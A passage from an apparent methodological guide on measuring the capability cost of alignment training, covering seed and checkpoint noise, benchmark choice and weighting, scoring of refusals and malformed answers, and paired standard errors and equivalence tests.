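| 0.008 | +0.16 |
| 0.009 | −0.06 |
| 0.010 | +0.04 |
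| 0.012 | +0.15 |
| 0.015 | −0.04 |
| 0.050 | −0.44 |

The table shows only one run per value, so chance could explain much of the pattern that Pollanen interprets as a sharp transition. Five Mistral runs at β = 0.006 had logic scores with a standard deviation of about 0.13, so the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.18. The drop of 0.22 between 0.008 and 0.009 is not much larger than that. In a separate test, five runs at 0.010 averaged +0.29. Mistral probably does better at that value than at the extremes, but the +0.04 from a single run was a poor estimate of its score.

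The other two models behaved differently. Qwen's scores changed smoothly with β, while LLaMA's logic scores stayed negative. LLaMA's logic scores also fell as the model separated preferred from rejected answers more clearly, which is what DPO trains it to do (correlation −0.91). Choosing the LLaMA version that did best on the training objective would therefore have tended to favor one that was worse at logic. In Mistral, the correlation was weakly positive (0.27).

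Pollanen also tested whether the order of training matters. One group of Mistral models trained at β = 0.01 for 200 steps, and another trained at 0.02 for 200 steps and then at 0.01 for 200 more. Over five seeds, the average logic score was +0.29 in the one-stage group and −0.12 in the two-stage group, a significant difference (p = 0.032). Pollanen concludes that the higher β did lasting damage. But the two-stage models trained for twice as long, which could also have caused the loss. A group trained at 0.01 for all 400 steps would have distinguished the two explanations. To keep such effects out of a tax estimate, researchers should start every setting from the same checkpoint, not from a model trained with another setting.

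### Noise between checkpoints

Scores fluctuate even when the training recipe stays the same. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) tested the last 30 checkpoints from the pretraining of a model with about a billion parameters. Accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, varied by up to 1.7 points. A tax of 1 point could appear or disappear depending on which of those checkpoints a team used.

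Averaging the scores of the last few checkpoints reduces this noise. Heineman and colleagues examined how often comparisons of small models correctly predict which of two pretraining datasets will produce the better large model. When they judged models by their average score on 30 tasks, the predictions were right 68.9 per cent of the time with final-checkpoint scores and 71.3 per cent with scores averaged across checkpoints. This modest improvement requires only some extra testing. For a tax estimate, researchers should average the same number of checkpoints in both arms, taken from a period when scores have levelled off. If capability is still falling, the average will make the loss look smaller than it is at the end of training.

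### Separating training noise from question noise

A measured tax depends on the training runs and on the questions in the benchmark. Adding questions makes the result depend less on which ones happen to be included, but only more training runs can reduce the effect of the seeds. If both arms answer the same questions, the variance of the estimated tax is roughly

$$\text{Var}(\hat T) \approx \frac{2\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{question}}^2}{M}$$

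$K$ is the number of runs per arm and $M$ is the number of questions. $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the standard deviation of the score across runs, and $\sigma_{\text{question}}$ is the standard deviation, across questions, of the difference between the arms. The formula leaves out the randomness in a model's answers, which researchers can reduce by having the model answer each question several times.

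Suppose $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is 1 point and $\sigma_{\text{question}}$ is 30 points.

| Runs per arm | Questions | Standard deviation of the tax |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.7 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1.4 points |
| 5 | 1,000 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 10,000 | 0.7 points |

In this case, adding four runs per arm helps more than adding 9,000 questions. Heineman and colleagues found that scores on their version of AutoBencher, a set of about 30,000 questions generated by a language model, fluctuated more between checkpoints than scores on a sample of 300 ARC-Easy questions.

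Repeating the training with more seeds can't make up for a benchmark that has too few questions. Pollanen's logic score is the average of three questions, so more seeds would not show how well the model handles logic in general. At β = 0.010, Mistral scored +2.38, −0.62 and −1.62 on them, and the average was positive only because of the first.

The safety gain is uncertain for the same reasons. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on harmless instructions, using five seeds for each combination of model and dataset, and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled. To separate the sources of noise, they tested some models five times with randomly sampled answers, and compared the five seeds with and without sampling. Without sampling, a model repeats the same answers, so differences between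 seeds must come from training.

In the most extreme case, a one-billion-parameter model fulfilled 73 per cent of the requests with one seed and 82 per cent with another. Random sampling of answers would produce a standard deviation of at most about 2 points on 440 requests, so the seed probably made a real difference. An error of that size can distort a comparison at equal safety gain. In the invented example with two methods, overestimating method 2's gain by 9 points would mean comparing it at a true gain of 31 instead of 40, so its tax would appear to be 1.1 points instead of 1.5.

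### How many runs to train

The cost of a run varies enormously, and so does the number of repeats that teams have managed.

| Experiment | Runs with the same recipe | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA on models with 1 and 7 billion parameters (Fraser and colleagues) | 5 | Small enough for an A100 GPU |
| Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI (Fraser and colleagues) | Several on the cheaper dataset | $17.42 or $37.95 in 2025, depending on the dataset |
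| LoRA on models with up to 671 billion parameters (Schreiber and Goldstein) | 2 | Not stated |
| Pretraining a model with 1 billion parameters (Heineman and colleagues) | 10 with different starting weights, 10 with different data orders | About 1,150 GPU hours |
| Pretraining a model with 6.9 billion parameters (Tice and colleagues) | 1 | About 20,000 GPU hours |

Five runs per arm is a reasonable minimum for fine-tuning models of up to about 8 billion parameters. The part of the standard deviation that comes from training falls from $1.4\sigma_{\text{run}}$ to $0.6\sigma_{\text{run}}$ with five runs, and only to $0.45\sigma_{\text{run}}$ with ten.

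For models with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters, a team may be able to afford only two or three runs. Pollanen recommends at least three runs near any setting that seems to work unusually well. Two runs can reveal an unstable result but are too few to measure it well. Schreiber and Goldstein found emergent misalignment in five open models, but three of those models showed it with only one of the two seeds. Repeating the aligned arm and its main control is usually a better use of the budget than adding arms with one run each.

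Repeating only the alignment stage and its control, as Tice and colleagues could have done with midtraining, doesn't measure the noise from pretraining. An estimate of the tax relative to a given starting checkpoint doesn't need to include that noise.

If each arm has only one run, the fluctuation between its last checkpoints roughly indicates the noise. In Heineman and colleagues' 20 repeated runs, benchmarks that fluctuated more between checkpoints also varied more between runs, with an R² of 0.82 for runs with different starting weights and 0.86 for runs with different data orders. The fluctuation is a good guide to which benchmarks are noisy, but it can't replace a standard deviation between runs, because checkpoints from one run share most of their training and may differ less than separate runs would. The evidence also comes from pretraining. A fine-tuning run is much shorter and may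 have only a few usable checkpoints, whereas Heineman and colleagues needed about 20 to estimate the fluctuation to within 20 per cent on most benchmarks.

Repeated runs of a smaller model are another rough guide to noise, but noise doesn't consistently rise or fall with model size. On GSM8K, the fluctuation between checkpoints fell from 15.3 per cent of the average score in a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 5.3 per cent at 7 billion and 2.4 per cent at 32 billion. On MMLU, across the same sizes, it rose from 1.0 to 2.3 per cent and then fell to 1.2 per cent. Models of the same size can also differ greatly in noise. With identical settings, the variance of Mistral's logic scores between seeds was 27 times that of LLaMA's.

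With one run per arm, a team can report how much two particular models differ, but it has little basis for attributing a difference of 1 or 2 points to the alignment method. A loss of 10 points that persists across the last several checkpoints is much harder to explain by chance.

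## Choosing benchmarks that favour neither model

Using more seeds and questions reduces random error, but it doesn't remove the bias that arises when the tests suit one model better than the other. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) divides evaluation into selecting the questions, scoring the answers and combining the scores. Researchers' choices at each step can change the size of the estimated tax or even its sign.

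Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) showed in *The Benchmark Lottery* that model rankings depend heavily on which tasks are chosen. They took the scores of about 55 models on SuperGLUE, a suite of eight language tasks, and ranked the models again using only some of the tasks. Across the 70 possible sets of four tasks, six different models came first, and almost 60 of the 70 top-three rankings differed from one another. In Long Range Arena, a suite for models that process long inputs, leaving out a single task sometimes changed which model came first.

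Many of the SuperGLUE models were variations on the same design, so their scores were probably close and their order easy to change. But an aligned model and its control are also closely related, and a tax of 1 or 2 points is small.

### Formats that suit one model

A pretrained model has learned to continue text, so it tends to do best on tests that ask for a continuation. In a "cloze" test, researchers give the model a question and check which possible answer it assigns the highest probability as a continuation. In a multiple-choice test, they list the answers and ask for a letter, which is easier for a model that has been trained on that format.

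A benchmark's format can decide the result even when the questions stay the same. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) compared base models trained before and after November 2023. For the same pretraining compute, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU in its usual multiple-choice format, but the difference in cloze format was small and not statistically significant. On ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, the newer models had no clear advantage in the usual cloze format but a large one in multiple-choice format. They probably scored higher because they were better at multiple choice, not because they knew more.

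*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) found a similar dependence on format within a single pretraining run. The model became competent at completing factual statements after 70,000 steps, at open questions after 85,000, at multiple choice after 99,000, and at a negated form of multiple choice after 868,000.

Other tests favour base models more directly. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compared the style of generated texts with that of human writing, and a base version of Llama 3.1 had the best overall result. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026), all but one of the base models beat their instruction-tuned versions on medical calculations when the prompt included one worked example. But in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), which covers statistical facts about populations, instruction-tuned models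 did at least as well as their base models in every family tested, and on some tasks only the base model scored zero.

These biases are largest when the comparison model is a pretrained starting checkpoint. Using a placebo or capability-only control that has also learned to answer in chat format removes much of the bias. With either comparison, it is sensible to test knowledge in both formats and report the results separately, holding prompts and elicitation effort equal.

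### Tests that are too easy or too hard

A test can also hide a loss from both models' scores. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, describe the expected score on a test by the curve

$$f(\theta) = \Phi\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ is the difficulty of the test, $a$ is how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The curve is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. Suppose $a$ is 1, the control's ability is 0 and alignment training has reduced the aligned model's ability to −0.3.

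| Test | Control | Aligned model | Measured tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy ($b = -2$) | 97.7% | 95.5% | 2.2 points |
| Medium ($b = 0$) | 50.0% | 38.2% | 11.8 points |
| Hard ($b = 2$) | 2.3% | 1.1% | 1.2 points |

In the scores that Lin and Lin analysed, the maths test MATH-500 was too easy to separate the strongest models and AIME was too hard to separate the weakest, so the right test depends on how strong the models are.

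*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) measured how well 60 benchmarks still separate the leading models. Older benchmarks separated them less well on average, and those with more questions separated them better. Its saturation index is $e^{-R^2}$, where $R$ is the gap between the top models' scores divided by its standard error. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) classes saturation of 0.9 or above as very high, which corresponds to a gap of less than about a third of a standard error.

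Such an index is useful for shortlisting tests based on other models' published scores. Applying it to the two arms of a tax study would be a mistake, because that would exclude every test on which alignment made no difference. Researchers can instead select tests by the starting checkpoint's score. A reasonable rule of thumb is to keep tests on which that score is between a quarter and three quarters of the way from chance to full marks, or about 44 to 81 per cent on a four-option test.

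For long tasks with tools, a team may be able to afford to run only part of a benchmark. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) compared ways of choosing that part by checking how closely each subset's ranking of models matched the full benchmark's. Subsets of medium-difficulty tasks never had a rank correlation below 0.56, where 1 means the same order. Random subsets usually matched well, but their correlation fell as low as −0.19. A tax study should use other models' results to judge the difficulty of the tasks before testing either arm.

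### Tests that overlap with the training data

A benchmark favours an arm that was trained on its subject. For example, a maths benchmark favours the placebo arm if the placebo data contains maths problems. Training data that includes copies of the benchmark's questions is a separate problem, because the model can answer those questions from memory.

*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a thorough search for overlap between 1,535 training tasks and 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks. The team looked for identical passages, then near-duplicates, and finally tasks with the same meaning in different words. They compared the full text of each task, without the answers.

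In a tax study, the search should cover everything that one arm trained on and the other didn't. Researchers can remove any copied question for both arms. If a whole subject appears in only one arm's data, they should leave benchmarks on that subject out of the average and report them separately. Tests of honesty such as TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions, often overlap with the alignment data in this way. They measure what the training was meant to improve, so their results should be reported with the safety gain.

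### Building the portfolio

A benchmark portfolio is the set of tests used for the estimate, together with their weights. Researchers can build one in five steps:

1. List the capabilities that matter to the people who will use the model.
2. Choose at least two tests for each capability, in different formats where possible, before seeing any result from either arm.
3. Drop tests that are too easy or too hard for the starting checkpoint, and tests that overlap with either arm's training data.
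4. Write down the weights and the scoring rules.
5. Run every test on every arm, and report each result as well as the weighted average.

For a general assistant, the list might look like this:

| Capability | Possible tests |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | PopQA (short factual answers), MMLU-Pro (multiple choice) |
| Reasoning | MATH, SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions in many subjects) |
| Code | HumanEval, MBPP (both ask for short programs) |
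| Long tasks with tools | Terminal-Bench (work on a command line), τ²-bench (customer service) |
| Instruction following | IFEval, FollowBench |
| Calibration (whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy) | Stated confidence on two further sets of questions |
| Languages | MGSM (school maths in several languages), XTREME |

Few teams could use this exact list, because HumanEval is too easy for a leading model and Terminal-Bench may be too hard for a small one.

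Using two tests per capability helps show when a result is specific to one test. If the aligned model loses 5 points on MMLU-Pro but none on PopQA, it may have become worse at multiple choice without losing much knowledge.

The safety gain also needs several tests. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranked 13 models by how often they gave unsafe answers, under several combinations of benchmark and scoring method. One model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine places. Fine-tuned models in the middle of the table had the least stable rankings, and many models in tax studies probably fit that description.

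### How the weights can change the sign

The scores below are invented. The last three columns show weights that a careful team could defend. The first gives all seven capabilities equal weight. The second weights each capability by its number of test questions, so that every question counts the same. The third weights each capability by the share of customers' requests that depend on it.

| Capability | Control | Aligned | Tax | Equal | By questions | By use |
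|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 62 | 60 | 2 | 1/7 | 40% | 20% |
| Reasoning | 55 | 52 | 3 | 1/7 | 20% | 10% |
| Code | 48 | 47 | 1 | 1/7 | 5% | 15% |
| Long tasks with tools | 30 | 33 | −3 | 1/7 | 5% | 20% |
| Instruction following | 68 | 76 | −8 | 1/7 | 10% | 25% |
| Calibration | 80 | 77 | 3 | 1/7 | 10% | 5% |
| Languages | 58 | 56 | 2 | 1/7 | 10% | 5% |
| **Weighted tax** | | | | **0.0** | **1.0** | **−1.5** |

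Depending on the weights, the same two models show no tax, a tax of 1 point or a gain of 1.5 points. A developer of a commercial assistant has good reason to use the third set of weights, while a researcher who wants to know whether alignment damages a broad range of abilities would probably choose the first. None of the three averages shows that the aligned model got worse at five of the seven capabilities, so the report has to include the individual results.

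Instruction following affects the result most. If the training was meant to improve it, the 8-point gain is an intended benefit and shouldn't also reduce the tax. With instruction following excluded, the equally weighted tax is 1.3 points.

A team that sets the weights after seeing such a table can produce almost any result it wants. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) automates a version of this for a legitimate purpose, by learning weights that make a set of benchmarks rank models in a chosen order. Someone could use the same technique to hide an alignment tax.

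Near-duplicate tests distort the average less visibly. If a portfolio contains five tests of school maths and one of translation, an average over tests gives maths five times the weight. Lin and Lin correct for this automatically by giving each benchmark the weight

$$u_i = \frac{1}{\sum_j k(d_{ij})}$$

where $d_{ij}$ is how much the descriptions of benchmarks $i$ and $j$ differ, and $k$ falls from 1 for identical descriptions towards 0 for unrelated ones. Two identical tests with no close neighbours each get a weight of one half. When Lin and Lin added copies of existing benchmarks to their data, models moved by an average of 0.63 places in the ranking, compared with 1.95 under equal weights. The weights made almost no difference to how well the ranking predicted results on other benchmarks. With only about fourteen tests, it is simpler to average within each capability first and then across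 capabilities.

### What CapTrack found

*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) assembles a much larger portfolio from 28 existing benchmarks to measure what models lose in post-training. It sorts capabilities into three groups.

| Group | What it covers |
|---|---|
| CAN: what the model can do when prompted well | Knowledge, reasoning, use of information in the prompt, faithfulness to sources, robustness to rewording, new domains and other languages |
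| WILL: what the model does by default | Willingness to answer, how much of the relevant information it includes, length and formatting |
| HOW: how reliably it carries out a request | Instruction following, output formats, tools, conversations with several turns, long documents, citations |

The team trained seven instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with up to 80 billion parameters, on general data mixed with legal or medical data. They used SFT, DPO, or SFT followed by DPO, and expressed each result as a percentage of the starting model's score. SFT reduced scores by an average of 12.66 per cent. DPO reduced them by less than 3 per cent, including in an extra experiment that matched the training conditions to rule out the data as the explanation.

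A study needs a broad portfolio of benchmarks because popular tests can miss large losses. After an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on legal data, its scores rose on two popular tests, by 0.4 per cent on MMLU-Pro and 0.7 per cent on IFEval, but its multilingual score fell by 16.4 per cent.

The effects of SFT on legal data also differed greatly between model families:

| Measure | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
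|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | −13.5% | −2.1% | −2.9% |
| Relevant information included | −14.1% | −0.9% | −18.5% |
| Length of answers | −35.8% | −3.4% | −39.3% |
| Use of formatting such as lists and tables | −41.3% | −6.9% | −46.5% |

Applying DPO after SFT restored most of Llama's instruction-following ability, reducing the loss to 1.7 per cent. Replacing the legal mixture with general data from Tülu 3 did not consistently reduce the losses, so they weren't specific to legal training.

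These figures don't measure an alignment tax, because the training was meant to teach law or medicine, the models had already been aligned, and the comparison was with the starting model rather than a control. All the models were also trained with one fixed configuration, and better tuning might have avoided some of the loss. Percentages can exaggerate losses on hard tests, since a drop in score from 10 to 8 counts as 20 per cent, the same as a drop from 80 to 64.

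The categories are still a good checklist for a tax study. The CAN and HOW groups fit the definition of capability used here. Most of the WILL group is better reported separately, since changes in refusals, length and formatting aren't always losses. Calibration is missing from the checklist and has to be added.

### Counting lost and gained questions

Even on a single test, an unchanged average can hide a large change. Harmon and colleagues therefore count the questions a model used to answer correctly and now gets wrong separately from those it has newly learned to answer. The same count works for a control and an aligned model. Suppose both answer 1,000 four-option questions and both score 70 per cent:

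| | Aligned model right | Aligned model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Control right** | 550 | 150 |
| **Control wrong** | 150 | 150 |

The tax is zero, but the aligned model has lost 150 answers and gained 150 others. Some of these changes are lucky guesses. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks one of the $k$ options at random. For every $k-1$ wrong guesses there is then about one lucky one, so a control with accuracy $a_C$ has a share $(1-a_C)/(k-1)$ of lucky answers. If the aligned model's accuracy is $a_A$ and the guesses are independent, the share of questions that appear lost by chance is

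$$L_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_C}{k-1}\,(1-a_A)$$

In the example this is 0.3/3 × 0.3 = 0.03, or 30 questions. That leaves 120 losses, and by the same calculation 120 gains, that guessing doesn't explain. (The paper's own illustration, a drop from 80 to 70 per cent, contains a slip. It reduces a raw loss of 10 per cent to about 6, but the formula gives 8.)

The correction is only approximate for two arms trained from the same checkpoint. They may share biases, such as a preference for option A, that make their guesses agree more often than the formula assumes. But sampling and training seeds change answers too, and the formula doesn't account for either. Comparing two control runs is a more direct check. If each run correctly answers 110 questions that the other gets wrong, alignment accounts for only about 40 of the 150 losses.

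Researchers can then look at which questions the model got better or worse at answering. Harmon and colleagues found that, after instruction tuning, the largest losses were in questions about culture and general knowledge, while maths improved substantially. An average over all subjects would have let the gains cancel the losses, even though better maths doesn't help someone asking about history.

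### Refusals, cut-off answers and unreadable answers

Most scoring programs give zero to anything that isn't a recognisable correct answer. This combines several kinds of failure that have different causes and remedies. In another invented example, two models answer 1,000 harmless questions:

| Outcome | Control | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 700 | 660 |
| Wrong | 270 | 250 |
| Refused | 5 | 40 |
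| Cut off by the length limit | 15 | 10 |
| Answer not found by the scoring program | 10 | 40 |

The usual score shows a tax of 4 points, yet the aligned model gave fewer wrong answers than the control. Suppose someone reads the responses in which the program couldn't find an answer, without knowing which model wrote them, and judges 7 of the control's and 30 of the aligned model's to be correct. The totals correct become 707 and 690, and the tax falls to 1.7 points. Most of the remaining tax comes from refusals.

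Such format changes do occur. Harmon and colleagues found that some models trained on code gave a number when the test asked for a letter, while others put the answer inside Python code. The measured loss depended heavily on how the scoring program extracted the answers. Yuan's "Item 1" problem was of the same kind.

These failures still matter, because if a customer's software reads the model's output, an answer in the wrong format is useless even when its content is right. Thede and colleagues handle this well by separately measuring how often the output can be parsed. A tax study should report a strict score, which requires the requested format, and a lenient score, which accepts any clear answer. For cut-off answers, researchers can rerun both models with a higher limit to see whether more space helps.

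### Giving both models the same preparation

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose another way to deal with unequal familiarity, which is to fine-tune every model on the same task data just before testing it. They fine-tuned 56 base models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. Before this, the newer models led by about 19 points on GSM8K. Afterwards, they had no significant lead on either benchmark.

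To check the method using only older models, they fine-tuned a copy of each on the task data. This created a gap much like the one between old and new models. Preparing the originals and the copies the same way then removed the gap. Multiple-choice training also closed the gaps on ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, which suggests that much of what the models learned was how to take multiple-choice tests.

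In a tax study, researchers would copy the control and the aligned model, prepare both copies in the same way, and test them. One objection is that nobody will deploy those copies. If the aligned model answers badly until someone fine-tunes it on multiple-choice questions, users of the deployed model still get the bad answers.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, accept that direct testing is the right way to judge whether a model is ready to deploy. They argue that testing after preparation measures a model's potential after adaptation, which matters to people choosing a model to fine-tune. Across 61 models and 24 benchmarks, preparation raised the average agreement between the benchmarks' rankings from 0.52 to 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is good evidence that direct scores partly reflect familiarity with particular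 tests.

Fine-tuning creates two further problems specific to the alignment tax. Even harmless data can weaken a model's safety training, so the fine-tuned copy may no longer be an aligned model. Training on hundreds of thousands of maths problems can also teach maths as well as the test format. If alignment training had damaged a model's arithmetic, this practice might repair it, and the equal scores afterwards would hide the loss.

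The choice of preparation data also affects scores. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) prepared one small maths model separately with 1,000 examples from each of several datasets, and its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 per cent depending on the dataset. Their alternative needs no training set. It applies reinforcement learning with a single solved example, then with the test questions themselves, without using their correct answers and rewarding whichever answer the model gives most often. Models did about equally well on questions held out from this process.

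With this preparation, an average gap of 27 points between a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model and its fine-tuned versions almost disappeared, though models trained on the outputs of the stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept a lead. *Leaderboard Incentives*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, supports equal preparation with a theoretical model of competing developers. In that model, equal preparation leads to a stable outcome that ranks models by their underlying quality, while current benchmarks lead to no stable outcome.

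For most purposes, the main estimate should come from direct testing, because that measures the model people will use. A second estimate, made after light preparation, helps to interpret the first. If the tax falls from 4 points to 1 after a few hundred practice questions, and the aligned copy still refuses harmful requests, the developer could probably recover most of the loss by adding similar examples to the training data. If the tax stays at 4 points, unfamiliarity with the test is much less likely to be the cause.

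## Stating uncertainty and testing for no loss

A measured tax of 1.5 points could come from a true tax of 3 points or of zero, depending on how many questions and training runs the estimate uses. Every estimate therefore needs an uncertainty interval, and a claim that alignment caused no loss needs a test that can support it.

### The standard error of a difference

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, suggests imagining that a benchmark's designers drew its $n$ questions at random from a huge pool of similar ones. The standard error is how much the score would typically vary from one such draw to another. If a model gets a share $p$ of the questions right,

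$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A model that scores 70 per cent on 1,000 questions has a standard error of 1.4 points. A 95 per cent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, and a 90 per cent interval extends 1.645 standard errors.

NIST's *New Report* summarises statistical guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in February 2026. It separates accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the imaginary pool of similar questions. Accuracy on the pool is less certain, so two models can differ significantly on the benchmark's questions but not on the pool. A tax study usually needs accuracy on the pool, because a developer wants to know whether the model got worse at maths in general. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST also recommends, in a separate draft on automated benchmarks, publishing standard errors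 or confidence intervals with every score.

If a control and an aligned model each scored about 70 per cent on separate sets of 1,000 questions, the difference between them would have a standard error of 2.0 points. But they normally answer the same questions, and a question that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other, so much of the luck cancels out. Let $b$ be the share of questions that only the control gets right and $c$ the share that only the aligned model gets right. The measured tax is $T = b - c$, the models disagree on a share $d = b + c$, and

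$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{d - T^2}{n}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

The formula follows from giving each question a value of 1 if only the control is right, −1 if only the aligned model is right, and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is $T$ and the average of their squares is $d$, so their variance is $d - T^2$. For a tax of a few points, $T^2$ is too small to matter.

With 10 per cent disagreement on 1,000 questions, the standard error is 1.0 point, half the unpaired figure. In the earlier example where the aligned model lost 150 answers and gained 150 others, disagreement is 30 per cent and the standard error is 1.7 points.

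Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, used paired comparisons to check whether making a model cheaper to run had damaged it. Storing part of a Llama model's working memory at lower precision reduced its score by 0.79 points over 25,282 questions. The two versions disagreed on 9.0 per cent of questions, so the paired standard error was 0.19 points and the loss was clearly real. An unpaired analysis would have given a standard error of 0.44 points and a 95 per cent interval that included zero.

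They also found that running the same model twice with identical settings changed the verdict on 1.3 per cent of questions. Different hardware or serving software changed it on up to 2.8 per cent. Both arms of a tax study should therefore use the same hardware and serving software.

These formulas are unreliable on small tests. In simulations by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5 per cent of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Paired intervals on small tests were also too narrow. *Position* recommends the Wilson interval, a standard correction, for a single score and a Bayesian method for paired scores. Unreliable intervals are most dangerous for claims of no loss. If two models agree on all 30 questions of a test, the paired formula gives a standard error of zero, which looks like proof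 that there is no tax. But two models that disagree on 9 per cent of such questions overall would agree on all 30 about 6 per cent of the time.

### Related questions, repeated answers and repeated runs

Many benchmarks contain groups of related questions. MGSM, for example, has 250 maths problems in ten languages each. A model that can't solve a problem in French will probably fail it in German too, so the 2,500 questions carry less information than 2,500 separate problems. Miller's clustered standard error allows for this by adding up the deviations within each group before squaring them:

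$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{g}\Big(\sum_{i \in g}(D_i - T)\Big)^2}$$

Here $D_i$ is the control's score on question $i$ minus the aligned model's, and $g$ runs over the groups. For single models, Miller found that accounting for clustering raised the standard error on MGSM from 0.86 to 1.62 points and roughly tripled it on the reading test DROP.

When planning a test, researchers can use the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. With $m$ questions per group and a correlation of $\rho$ between questions in the same group, it is $1 + (m-1)\rho$.

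Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how large the problem can be on a maths benchmark that generates variants from templates. A small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, ordinary 95 per cent intervals contained the true score only 51 per cent of the time. Resampling whole templates raised this to 85 per cent, which is still too low, because ten templates give little information about how much templates vary. Estimating $\rho$ from earlier results on other questions worked better.

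These figures are for single scores. A template's difficulty cancels out of a paired comparison if it is the same for both models, so a tax study should calculate $\rho$ from the differences $D_i$. The correlation may then be much smaller, unless alignment lowers the model's performance across whole templates.

Sampling several answers to each question also reduces noise, but it can't remove the variance that comes from the choice of questions. In Miller's example, where difficulty is spread evenly, two answers per question cut the variance of a score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. The standard error should then be calculated from the spread of the per-question averages, because repeated answers to one question don't count as independent questions.

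Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are, is a poor substitute. In a hypothetical true-or-false test in the same paper, making the model always give its likelier answer raised its accuracy from 67 to 75 per cent. Developers should test at the temperature their users will get.

None of these intervals accounts for differences between training runs, which on a large benchmark can be larger than the noise from the questions. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) compressed four models with two methods, using five seeds to choose the text that guided the compression. On MMLU's 14,042 questions, each score had a question-level standard error of about 0.4 points, but the standard deviation between seeds was 0.5 to 2.5 points. In five of eight comparisons, changing the seed reversed which method did better. The same could easily happen with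 two fine-tuning recipes, although compression isn't alignment training.

A few runs give only a poor estimate of the variation between them, so the interval also has to be wider. When that variation is the main source of uncertainty, a 90 per cent interval extends 1.86 standard errors on each side of the estimate with five runs per arm, and 2.92 with two.

### Testing many benchmarks

If a portfolio has 14 independent tests and alignment affects none of them, the probability of finding at least one significant difference by chance at the usual 5 per cent level is $1 - 0.95^{14}$, or 51 per cent.

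Holm's method corrects for running 14 tests. Researchers sort the tests by p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no true difference. They compare the smallest p-value with 0.05/14, the next with 0.05/13, and so on, and stop at the first p-value above its threshold.

A team can also run a single test across all benchmarks. Kübler and colleagues compared three such tests. Pooling every question into one large test worked best when a loss was spread over many tasks. Testing the largest drop, with a threshold adjusted for having selected it, worked best when the loss was confined to one task. Fisher's method, which combines the p-values, did reasonably well in both cases. A team that expects alignment to damage only one ability should choose the largest-drop test before it sees the results.

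A study claiming that every benchmark is unharmed needs no correction for multiple testing if each benchmark must pass its own test, because a single failure defeats the claim. However, requiring every test to pass reduces statistical power, the probability of success when the claim is true. If fourteen independent tests have 80 per cent power each, they will all pass only 4 per cent of the time, even when no benchmark is harmed.

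A sensible protocol first tests the portfolio's weighted average, which can be estimated more precisely than the score on any single benchmark. It also sets a separate, wider limit on the loss for each capability, because the average could hide a loss on one of them.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "no tax"

A difference is usually called significant when its 95 per cent interval excludes zero. Small tests give wide intervals, which are more likely to include zero, so a small test can easily miss a real tax. With 200 questions and 10 per cent disagreement, a measured tax of 3 points has an interval from −1.4 to 7.4. This tax isn't significant, but the data are also compatible with a loss of 7 points.

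An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Researchers fix a margin in advance, such as 2 points, and start by assuming that the true difference is at least that large. They then run two one-sided tests, one against a loss of 2 points or more and one against a gain of 2 points or more, each with a 5 per cent risk of error. Both possibilities are rejected exactly when the 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin. A 90 per cent interval is used because it leaves 5 per cent on each side, matching the two tests. The overall risk of wrongly declaring equivalence stays at 5 per cent because the true difference can't be both a loss and a gain.

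The invented results below all assume 10 per cent disagreement and a margin of 2 points.

| Questions | Measured tax | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.0 | −2.7 to 4.7 | No | Not shown |
| 5,000 | 0.2 | −0.5 to 0.9 | No | Yes |
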